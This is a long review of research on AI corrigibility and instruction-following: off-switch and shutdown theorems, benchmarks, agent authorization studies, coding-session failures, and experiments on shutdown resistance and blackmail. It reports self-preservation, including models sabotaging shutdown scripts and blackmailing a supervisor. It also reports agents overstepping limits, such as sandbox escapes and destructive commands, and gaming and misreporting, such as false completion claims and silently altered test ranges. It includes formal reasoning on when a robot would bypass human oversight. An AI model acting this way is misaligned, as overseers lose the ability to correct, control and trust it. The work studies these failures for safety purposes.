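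Langosco and colleagues set these traps on purpose. But CoinRun's designers built the game to study how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels, and they still put the coin at the same end every time. If specialists in the subject can leave such a coincidence in a simple game, even competent developers are unlikely to find all of them in a language model's training. The resulting failures are human error in the wide sense, but only sometimes in the narrow sense.

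### The off-switch game

The coin agent had no one to correct it while it ran. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would let a person stop it.

Their robot is considering an action worth U to the person it works for. It wants what is best for her but does not know U, only how likely the various values are. It has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the off switch. This is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs.
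- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and defer to her, so that she either allows it or switches the robot off.

If she is a perfect judge, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring is then worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, deferring is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

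Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.8 to U being +10 and 0.2 to U being −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring to a perfect judge has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she stops the action whenever it would do harm.

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e. She allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the harmful one with probability e, so deferring is worth

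0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. If she errs more often than that, a robot acting in her best interest will bypass her.

In the off-switch game, a person's mistakes weaken the robot's reason to obey her, and the robot may even be right to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. This differs from the common view, in which people's mistakes explain why an otherwise obedient machine does damage.

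The more confident the robot is, the less human error it tolerates. If it gives the action a 0.98 probability of being good instead of 0.8, acting is worth 9.4 and deferring is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, where e is the person's error rate, so it defers only to someone who errs less than about 4% of the time. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring to someone who never errs, and loses by deferring to anyone else.

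The constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and allow an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. The conclusion is much the same. With the original beliefs, deferring is no longer worthwhile once she blocks the good action about 37% of the time and allows the harmful one about 26% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, on the grounds that the original assumptions were typically unrealistic.

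Designers cannot just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that, in their game, the person is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

An AI's incentive to defer also depends on what it and the human can each observe. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI can always defer to a rational person who knows everything relevant, but has no incentive to defer if it can see everything that she sees. Simple changes that give her more information, or the AI less, may make the AI less willing to defer. This is discouraging for highly capable systems, whose supervisors may know little that the system does not.

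### A mistake that disables its own remedy

The robot in the off-switch game is unsure what the person wants, but its beliefs about what she might want are sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what would happen if a programmer got those beliefs wrong. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to serve a person's goals while learning what they are from her behaviour.)

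In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and only she knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the robot's reward function, so that it counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever she tells it, because it values both possible outcomes at more than 1. In 5% of cases the error is present and the action is harmful. These cases reduce her average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the most she can gain from either action.

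Giving the person an off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects to do better by carrying on. Carey therefore considered a robot with shutdown built into its code. The person can then earn 0.9 on average by ordering the safe action and shutting the robot down if it does something else. But if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works, the losses return.

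Carey tried two ways of removing the robot's reason to avoid the switch. A large reward for shutting down is useless because it also makes a robot without the error shut down. Giving the robot exactly the reward it would have received by carrying on works if avoiding the switch has some disadvantage for the robot, but fails if avoiding it brings even a slight benefit. He concluded that the shutdown mechanism should be a small module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors.

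A wrong sign is about as clear a case of human error, in the narrow sense, as there is. But when the person then clearly orders the machine to stop, it ignores the order. Samuel would be right that the fault came from the programmer, and Wiener would be right that the machine escaped control.

Subtler mistakes are more likely than a wrong sign. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that the standard models of human behaviour, which researchers use to infer what people want from what they do, are wrong in most applications. A machine that relied on such a model could be confidently wrong about what someone wants, even if its code had no errors.

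### The shutdown problem

Carey was testing a standard that Nate Soares and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, set in 2015 for what they called a corrigible system. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a corrigible system tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops.

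Soares and colleagues found it hard to make a machine accept shutdown by adjusting its goals. Suppose a machine expects a score of A if it carries on and B if someone presses its shutdown button. If A is larger, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If B is larger, it gains by pressing the button itself or provoking someone else to. Both incentives disappear only if A and B are exactly equal, but then the machine has no reason to protect the button either. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result this work achieved was a robot that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

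In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about a wider class of agents. The first is that an agent that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it to be pressed will try to get it pressed. This assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead, and does not mind the act of interfering with the button in itself.

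Thornley's second theorem shows that a useful agent will usually care whether anyone presses the button, whereas an agent that did not care might escape the result above. He imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. It can discover zero to five facts in a short run before shutdown, or zero to five in a long run, which gives 36 pairs of one short and one long run. If the agent can compare any two outcomes, it can be indifferent between the runs in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one of the runs, which gives it a reason to delay or hasten shutdown.

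According to the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to avoid shutdown. For example, an agent that would rather find 101 facts at the next step than 50 now would give up the 50 to avoid a shutdown that would stop it finding the 101. But an agent with no patience would be nearly useless.

Thornley doubts that training the agent to dislike interfering with the button would give any real assurance, for the same reason that the coin agent failed. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still hide its behaviour, talk people out of pressing it, or build a decoy. Its dislike of interfering might also be strong enough during training but too weak to stop it when it has much more to gain.

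Thorstad objects that Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog prefers to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will also mind defying them. Such an agent violates Thornley's assumption that it does not care, for its own sake, whether it interferes with the shutdown button.

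This is a sound objection to treating the theorem as a prediction, but it is weaker as reassurance. An agent with Carey's sign error would draw the wrong conclusion from the request, and whether training can make an agent care about people's wishes is the point in dispute. Thorstad is mainly addressing arguments that AI might cause an existential catastrophe. He thinks an agent that sometimes fails to do what people want is very different from one that destroys them after an emphatic warning, so his view still allows for a good deal of ordinary disobedience.

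In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar present another theorem, about an agent that faces a situation unlike anything in its training. According to Thorstad, they assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any objective that would have produced the best behaviour in training. For each objective that favours shutting down, there are others that fit the training equally well but favour carrying on, so the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

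Thorstad replies that training constrains what a system does in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. The coin experiment partly supports him, since the agent did not pick an objective at random in the new levels. It applied what it had learned in training, although it had learned the wrong objective.

### Training for obedience and building in limits

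A more direct approach is to train a system to follow instructions, including an instruction to stop, so that obedience does not have to depend on some other goal. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an AI that chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask a person. The AI learns to defer through the rewards it receives, without the uncertainty built into the off-switch game.

In the worked example, this amounts to adding a bonus, b, for deferring, so that deferring is worth 8 − 12e + b. With a bonus of 4, the robot defers to anyone who errs less than two thirds of the time. With a bonus above 8, it defers even to someone who is always wrong, who would block every good action and allow every harmful one. If training works as intended, a designer can make the robot as obedient as she likes, but a more obedient robot will carry out more of people's mistakes.

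Some evidence suggests that instructions alone can help. In the coding experiment in *Corrigibility Transformation*, the researchers rewrote the goal they gave the models so that it would accept changes, and the models no longer tried to avoid shutdown. The rewrite was not meant to make the models work honestly, and they still pursued the goal of passing the tests.

Thornley has also worked on training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, did this with agents that collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents learned to choose almost at random between short and long runs, while collecting coins efficiently within each. Thorstad objects that they would still choose at random even if the longer run offered vastly more coins, which would greatly reduce their performance.

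Designers can also set limits that do not depend on the system's own decisions. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has no information about being shut down and could not prevent it, so people can turn it off whatever its objective. An agent that can access the internet and run code is harder to contain, and may start other programs. *Human Control* (2023) therefore separates an AI's decision to obey from whether it and any agents it has created have shut down. A designer who controls an agent's permissions and the computer it runs on can shut the agent down even if it decides not to obey, as long as it cannot get round those controls.

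### How far language models fit

The off-switch game and the shutdown theorems assume that a system has settled preferences and definite beliefs, and chooses whatever its preferences favour. Nobody can read the values of U and e from inside a language model. A language model's behaviour also depends on wording and context in ways that these formal models leave out, and the model has usually been trained extensively to follow instructions.

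In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested how seven language models respond to requests to stop. They inserted the requests into records of partly completed computing tasks and gave the models a way to check the operator's digital signature. The models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of cases on two sets of standard programming and computing tasks, and in 1.4% of cases in recorded sessions with software developers. The highest failure rate for a single model in any of these settings was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B.

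Agents of the kind in Thornley's first theorem would reliably try to prevent shutdown if they preferred to keep running. These models nearly always stopped when asked, which suggests that training for obedience works much better than one would expect from the theorem alone. But the experiment did not test whether they would try to keep anyone from asking.

Some of the results resemble the off-switch game, because a stop request from an unknown source, like one from an unreliable person, is weak evidence of what the operator wants. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Qwen's non-compliance rate on one set of tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. They also planted false stop requests in files that the models read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a genuine request, stopped for 26 of 32 false ones, while Qwen stopped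 for none.

The game does not explain why some models confirmed that a request was genuine but kept working anyway. One of them, Kimi K3, verified a scheduled shutdown but asked to postpone it, giving the reason that it had not yet submitted a finished repair. Such explanations may not reveal what caused the behaviour. Still, training rewards models for finishing tasks, and a strong habit of doing so could produce this behaviour without any calculation about the off switch.

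## How often AI systems follow instructions in tests and in daily use

Requests to shut down are unusual. Most instructions people give AI systems concern ordinary matters, such as the length of a report or which files to leave alone. In a test, researchers know how many instructions they gave, so they can calculate the share a system followed. Records of daily use mostly cover failures that somebody noticed, and nobody counts the instructions that systems followed.

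### Scoring an instruction

The simplest benchmarks use instructions that a program can check. IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, has about 500 prompts built from 25 types of instruction, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning AI at least three times. The program marks each instruction as followed or not. Researchers report either the share of instructions a model followed or, more strictly, the share of answers in which it followed all of them.

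A program cannot check whether a paragraph explains the origins of a sports championship, so researchers use a second model to judge whether instructions about content were followed. This is less reliable than checking with a program. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested models on up to ten simple instructions at once, about keywords, length and format. With ten instructions, a judge model passed 65.7% of the answers but a program passed only 21.3%, according to Kutomanov's review of this research, *Instruction Capacity* (2026).

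An answer can also pass every check and be useless. A model that wrote "AI" 401 times would satisfy both instructions quoted from IFEval. Using the same checks as a training reward encourages reward hacking. To make this harder, *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that also scores content. The model drafts a document from an outline, and each instruction applies to one section. In one example, the section on the history of the Ice Hockey World Championships has to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and trace the event back to its first official tournament.

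### From a few instructions to hundreds

Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 models in 2026. The scores below are weighted shares of the instructions each model followed, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Short outline, fewest instructions | Short outline, most instructions | No outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
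| Claude Fable 5 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

In tasks with an outline, the best models follow nearly all the instructions when there are few, and lose only a few points when there are many more. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, loses a third of its score. All the stronger models do worse on tasks without an outline, where every instruction applies to the whole document. These tasks contain far fewer instructions, and Goldstein and colleagues say that the number of instructions does not explain the drop. Their judge model agreed only moderately well with human judges, so small differences between models mean little.

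Following every instruction is much harder than following most of them. In IFScale, a 2025 benchmark, models had to write a business report that included up to 500 given words. At 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them, about 340. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models with between 10 and 160 rules. According to Kutomanov, by 80 rules almost every answer from each model broke at least one.

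Results for agents are older. AgentIF, another benchmark from 2025, combines a user's request with the long instructions that companies write for real agents, including conditional rules and descriptions of tools. The best model fully complied with fewer than 30% of these instructions. Newer models probably do better, but a score near 97% on a short document doesn't show how well they would follow instructions like these.

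Models also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on. In SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark of 50-turn conversations, compliance with a single instruction fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last, and compliance with several at once fell by more than 38%. When the researchers replaced an instruction halfway through, compliance returned to its initial level before falling again.

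Most of these failures look more like forgetting than refusal. When IFScale gave models very many instructions, their errors were mainly omissions. In an earlier test, MMMT-IF, repeating all the instructions at the end of the conversation raised the share that models followed by an average of 22.3 percentage points. A model that objected to the instructions would have had no reason to follow more of them after they were repeated. These benchmarks therefore give little evidence that models have purposes of their own, but they do show that models don't carry out every instruction they can understand.

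### Why 99% may not be enough

If a system follows each instruction with probability p, and its failures are independent, the chance that it follows all n of them is pⁿ. For 100 instructions,

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

A system that follows each instruction 99% of the time therefore has only a 37% chance of following all 100. At 99.9%, it has a 90% chance. For a 99% chance, it could fail on only about one instruction in 10,000. By the same calculation, if 21.3% of answers follow all ten instructions, as in the test that a program scored, the model follows each one about 86% of the time.

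Independence between failures is a strong assumption. If a model tends to break several instructions in the same task, more of its tasks will be free of breaches than independence would predict. In the extreme case, a model that follows 99% of instructions could break all 100 instructions in one task out of 100 and none in the rest, completing 99% of tasks without a breach.

The calculation also treats all instructions as equally important. A report that is ten words short is unlikely to harm anyone, but an agent can delete a database by breaking a single instruction, as one did on Replit (described in a later section). A human assistant who was 99% reliable would face the same odds, but an employer would have more time to notice a problem with someone who handles a few dozen instructions a day than with an agent that takes hundreds of steps in an hour.

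### When agents exceed their authority

The benchmarks so far test whether a model does what the instruction asks for. An agent can also do the task and then do something else that nobody authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, found this in 19.2% of runs.

For each task, the researchers wrote what they call an authorization contract, which contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions that go beyond what the user authorised. A run counts as a breach if the agent takes any listed action, whether or not harm follows. In one task, the user asks an agent to find out why a program will not compile and lets it consult an online forum. The agent finds the right answer but exceeds its authority by also posting sensitive code in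 a reply from the user's account. An agent that deleted emails after its user had asked only for suggestions, as in the mailbox incident described later, would commit a breach even if the emails were junk.

Zhang and colleagues began with 44 documented cases in which real agents had gone too far. They used these to create 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and healthcare, with AI models doing much of the writing. They tested four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. They ran every task once with each combination, for a total of 6,864 runs. A separate model judged each run, and a person who checked 100 of these judgements agreed with 97.

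Breach rates across combinations ranged from 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, for GLM 5.3. More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Models that completed more tasks did not consistently commit fewer breaches. GLM 5.3 finished about 95% of its tasks but had the highest rates of finishing them in an unauthorised way. Gemini 3.8 Flash sometimes exceeded its authority without finishing the task. When asked to find a target figure in its workspace, it searched elsewhere on the computer and read a private finance file before running out of steps.

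Each task puts pressure on the agent. In some tasks, an attacker has planted a false instruction or a forged approval. In others, there is no attacker and the pressure is ordinary, such as a vague request or an authorised method that takes more steps than an unauthorised shortcut. In 87 pairs of otherwise similar tasks, agents committed breaches in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under attack. Developers have worked hard to make models resist planted instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

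Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. This would be true only if ordinary tasks were as tempting as theirs, which they chose because agents had gone wrong in similar situations. The sandbox also left the unauthorised actions technically possible, whereas a real company can block many of them. Two other features of the study lower the figure. The study counts only the actions listed for each task, so it would miss other kinds of overstepping, and no run lasted much longer than five minutes.

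The 19.2% also doesn't measure how often agents broke explicit prohibitions, because the designers kept warnings against the listed actions out of the materials. Agents had to infer the limits from what the user asked for. In a few kinds of task, the user's words were vague, ambiguous or contradictory, and a defender of the common view could reasonably blame some of those breaches on the instruction. That is harder in the forum task, because permission to consult a forum does not normally include permission to publish someone's code there.

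Agents that asked the user a question before finishing committed breaches in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for model, harness, effort and subject area, but it does not prove that asking caused the lower rate. The simulated user always replied and never approved a listed action. Real people are sometimes away, and may tire of questions and approve things without reading them.

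### What goes wrong in coding sessions

Real developers change their minds and give instructions as they go. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in 20,574 recorded sessions with coding agents from 1,639 software projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. The developers had made these sessions public.

The researchers counted a failure only if the developer objected to it or corrected it in the conversation. They had GPT-5.4 read each session and extract possible failures, with quotations as evidence, which produced 29,896 episodes. In a second pass, the model removed episodes that the evidence did not support, such as those where it had flagged something the developer had not minded. This left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

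GPT-5.4 then labelled what had gone wrong and why, using categories the researchers had developed. An episode could have more than one label. Of the 16,118 episodes:

- 38.33%, or about 6,180, broke an explicit constraint that the developer had set.
- 26.95%, or about 4,340, misread what the developer wanted.
- 22.58% included a false report by the agent about its own work, for example that it had finished.
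- 15.36%, or about 2,480, had an underspecified instruction as a cause.

The last of these is the study's closest measure of human error in the narrow sense, but it overcounts such error because competent developers also leave things out of their requests. The figure was much higher, at 44.10%, among episodes where the agent misread the developer's intent. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages of results, and got a page that kept loading more as the user scrolled.

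By contrast, the largest group of causes (36.49%) was labelled as failure to follow an instruction the agent had clearly received. This cause accounted for nearly three quarters of the broken constraints. For example, agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to, or turned a one-line database change into a large migration. In the worst cases, they ran destructive commands without permission.

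In another 26.85% of episodes, the cause was unclear from the conversation. Underspecified instructions account for 15.36% of all episodes if they caused none of these unclear cases, and about 21% if they caused the same proportion of them as of the rest. Both figures are uncertain because two experts agreed on the cause in only 65% of a sample, and the model matched their final answer in 72%. The study also had no category for other human mistakes, such as giving an agent access it did not need.

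None of these figures shows how often agents break constraints, because the researchers did not count the constraints that agents respected. Shares of episodes can also mislead when comparing settings. In the study, broken constraints made up 49.49% of episodes in command-line sessions but only 32.26% in code editors. However, there were 0.051 episodes per developer message on the command line and 0.132 in editors, which works out to about 2.5 broken constraints per 100 messages on the command line and 4.3 in editors. The command line therefore appears to have had the lower rate despite its larger share. This calculation is rough, and a message on the command line may set off much more work, since developers tend to hand over larger jobs there.

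The sample is also selective. Developers who publish their sessions are probably more enthusiastic about these tools than most, and private company projects are missing. Developers are also more likely to object when an agent breaks a rule than when it makes a small coding mistake, which they may fix without comment, so broken rules look like a larger part of the problem than they are.

Most of the failures were annoying rather than dangerous, with 90.50% of episodes leading only to extra effort or lost trust. Only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent had overstepped an explicit limit, in one case by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. The developers were watching, though, and in 91.49% of the cases where the conversation showed how a problem ended, the agent fixed it only after the developer objected. Tang and colleagues doubt that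 this protection will last as people leave agents to work alone for longer.

### Agents that correct human mistakes

Poor instructions do not always lead to failure. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, Inguglia (2026) gave the same written specification to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents had to add 100 simulated signals from merging black holes to simulated detector noise and then try to recover them.

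The specification did not match the computer system in three places. It called for a command option that did not exist, numbered the data files from 1 to 100 when they ran from 0 to 99, and required a file format that the first output did not have. A machine that followed the specification exactly would have stopped or failed. Both agents fixed all three problems and recovered all the signals. Codex reported each problem and restarted the affected step, taking about 16 minutes. Claude Code did not mention its corrections and finished in 3.4 minutes.

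In a second run, Inguglia asked for weaker signals, with strengths between 7 and 50. A signal counted as detected only if it came out above 8. Codex used the requested range and missed one signal, which came out at 7.97. Claude Code raised the minimum to 8 without mentioning it and detected every signal. Inguglia says the agents interpreted an ambiguous instruction differently, but the requested range was clear enough, and he accepts that Codex followed it more faithfully. Claude Code's change also removed the signals most likely to be missed, which partly explains its perfect score.

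Each agent did one simple task twice, so the test cannot show which product is better or how often either corrects a bad specification. Claude Code departed from the specification in both runs, which rescued the first but distorted the second. It did not report its changes, so a scientist would have had to inspect the work to tell whether they had helped or done harm.

### Complaints and serious incidents

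People outside software development have similar complaints. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI. With the help of a model, they found 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a delegated task badly, and they sorted the 6,623 separate failures in these posts into 23 categories.

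Users most often complained that the agent kept running without making progress, which accounted for 15.4% of failures. The next most common complaints were that it ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%) or departed from an agreed plan (11.5%). In another 7.5% of failures, the agent did work outside the task, and in 4.2% it took an important step without asking. In 1.2%, it asked for permission it did not need. Asking more questions might prevent some of the breaches that Zhang and colleagues measured, but it would also annoy some users.

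These are shares of the complaints that people chose to post, which Mittal and colleagues found to be a poor guide to what users experience. They showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, with 14 to 17 rating each category. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had essentially no correlation with how many of these users had experienced it. For example, 13 of 16 raters had encountered an agent that was too flattering or apologetic, but none of the 73 users mentioned this when first asked for an example of a failure. Users also rated the more serious failures as harder to notice, so those may be especially rare in complaints.

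The taxonomy cannot be used to divide blame between people and machines. Mittal and colleagues defined a failure as a departure from what the user expected, which can include things the user never asked for. They also left out cases where an agent was not capable of the task.

Trends in both the Reddit complaints and the coding sessions are compatible with agents that follow instructions better than they used to. On Reddit, the group of complaints that includes ignored instructions and broken plans fell from 31.43% of the total to 20.65% over the period. In the coding sessions, the share of episodes with a broken constraint rose, but failures of all kinds became less frequent per message, so the share may have risen only because coding errors declined faster than broken constraints did.

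METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, looked for more serious behaviour in its Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Some agents broke out of their isolated environments, gave themselves greater access or invented results. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent exceeded the limits of its task and acted deceptively. In five, it took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the record of what it had done, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

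The 44 cases are not a representative sample. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting from a larger set that included more than 100 solutions they considered cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models, and companies shared the last two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it publishes more than how its models behave. A company that reported nothing would not appear in the list, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

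METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the list is useful evidence that agents can go against a user's intention without anyone trying to make them. Even a few such cases refute the claim that a trained model always does what its user wants, but they cannot show whether the fault lay in the training, the test or the instruction. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to run the models involved, search the training data for similar incidents, and remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes.

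## Experiments that set an instruction against a goal

The incidents that METR collected show agents going against what their users wanted, but not why they did it. Researchers can get closer to the cause with an experiment in which they give a model a task, add an instruction that gets in the way of the task, and then change only the wording of that instruction. If clearer wording stops the deviation, the person who wrote the first version bears much of the blame, but the writer is harder to blame if some deviation persists under the clearest wording anyone can think of.

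### A shutdown message in the middle of a test

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer, using a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, a message warned the model that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The model could then allow the shutdown, or bypass the script and keep working.

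In some runs, Palisade told the model beforehand to allow the shutdown. In its first results, from May 2025, o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, interfered with the shutdown in seven of 100 such runs. A later version of the experiment covered 13 models. Thorstad reports that the three most capable (o3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs when they weren't told to allow the shutdown. He doesn't find this surprising, because they had a task to finish and no reason to see the shutdown as more than an interruption.

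When Palisade told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when Palisade made clear that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when Palisade told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought the instructions might not have made clear to the models which of the user's wishes took priority. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* describes how the team rebuilt the experiment and ran each of several versions 1,000 times with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to submit all its answers at the end, so an early shutdown would lose the work it had already done.

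| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown message comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

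The DeepMind team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, so the 7% in the first row is the share of runs in which Gemini complied at once. Not all of the other 93% were sabotage, as the model often just tried to submit its answers early or save its work. Palisade counted only runs in which a model got round the shutdown. Some of the failures in the second row were more serious, including attempts to disable the script after a clear request to comply.

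Gemini's written reasoning suggests why. In a third of its failures in the first version, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. In the second version, where the user had asked it to comply, that share was 89%. Failures without this suspicion therefore fell from about 62% of all runs to under 2%. A model classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behaviour, but the pattern is consistent with Gemini having mostly accepted the instruction and sometimes mistaken the situation for a puzzle.

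Perfect compliance over 1,000 runs also doesn't rule out rare failures. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the resistance might reappear with more runs or a modified test.

### Palisade's answer, and the argument over motive

Palisade had meanwhile tested clearer wording, and its *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) lists a series of increasingly firm instructions. A fairly mild one asked the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", and the firmest added that this took priority over everything else. Resistance became less common but did not disappear.

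The milder instruction seems to leave little ambiguity, because it says what to do about the unfinished task. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in its own version of the test and confirmed that it worked less well than the team's own wording. The team had added a sentence telling the model to keep using the command that fetched the next problem, after noticing that Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently because it took this to be the way to accept a shutdown. That misunderstanding can't explain the resistance Palisade recorded, because a model that did nothing would not have got round the shutdown. The DeepMind team did not test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most.

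The two groups disagree less about motive than the headlines suggested. A member of Palisade's team said that the behaviour comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, not a general wish to survive. The DeepMind results support this, since the models complied when they had already finished their tasks, and also when told that a newer model would replace them.

But finishing first would make no difference to Russell's argument about the coffee robot, because the robot loses nothing if someone switches it off after it has delivered the coffee. One commenter on the DeepMind post similarly argued that a system does not need a lasting wish to survive, because it can work out separately in each task that staying on would help. The commenter argued that explicit instructions overrode this reasoning in 2025, but that people would have to write one for every unwanted shortcut, and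 that the reasoning would get stronger as developers trained models on longer tasks.

The DeepMind side replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model takes its goal from the user's words, the user can state a limit the same way and rank it above the goal. A model with its own goal, carried from one task to the next, might ignore the limit. They regard the first kind of model as a dangerous tool and the second as a dangerous agent in its own right.

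Another commenter compared the test to a maths quiz in which you have been told to let anyone who asks take your pen. Hiding the pen would be odd, however much you wanted to finish. A DeepMind researcher thought an escape room was a better comparison. If a voice announced that taking the next key would end the game early, many players would assume that getting the key anyway was the real puzzle. This is a reasonable explanation for Gemini's behaviour, but a system that treats a genuine warning as part of a game would be unsafe to put in charge of a power station.

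Rajamanoharan and Nanda classify such behaviour as an accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended, and they blame unclear instructions. They add that users can't easily be sure an instruction covers every situation the model may meet. The behaviour is therefore a poor example of human error in the narrow sense. The team found the wording that worked by reading the model's reasoning after it had failed. A user who told a model it must comply and saw it comply 84% of the time had not made a mistake that ordinary competence would have prevented.

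The result also conflicts with the off-switch game, in which a robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to defer to her. Gemini was unsure but mostly tried to save its work. In 2026, Biyani and colleagues tested newer models on more ordinary tasks and found much lower rates of non-compliance.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put models in situations where pursuing a goal meant hurting someone, whereas disobedience in the shutdown tests harmed nobody. In the best-known scenario, a model could infer from a company's emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model could threaten to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In the main version, the company's new plans also conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions.

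Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 of 100 runs each, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. Nobody had asked for blackmail or forbidden it. Anthropic then told the models not to endanger people or use anyone's personal affairs as leverage. These instructions made blackmail less common but fell far short of eliminating it.

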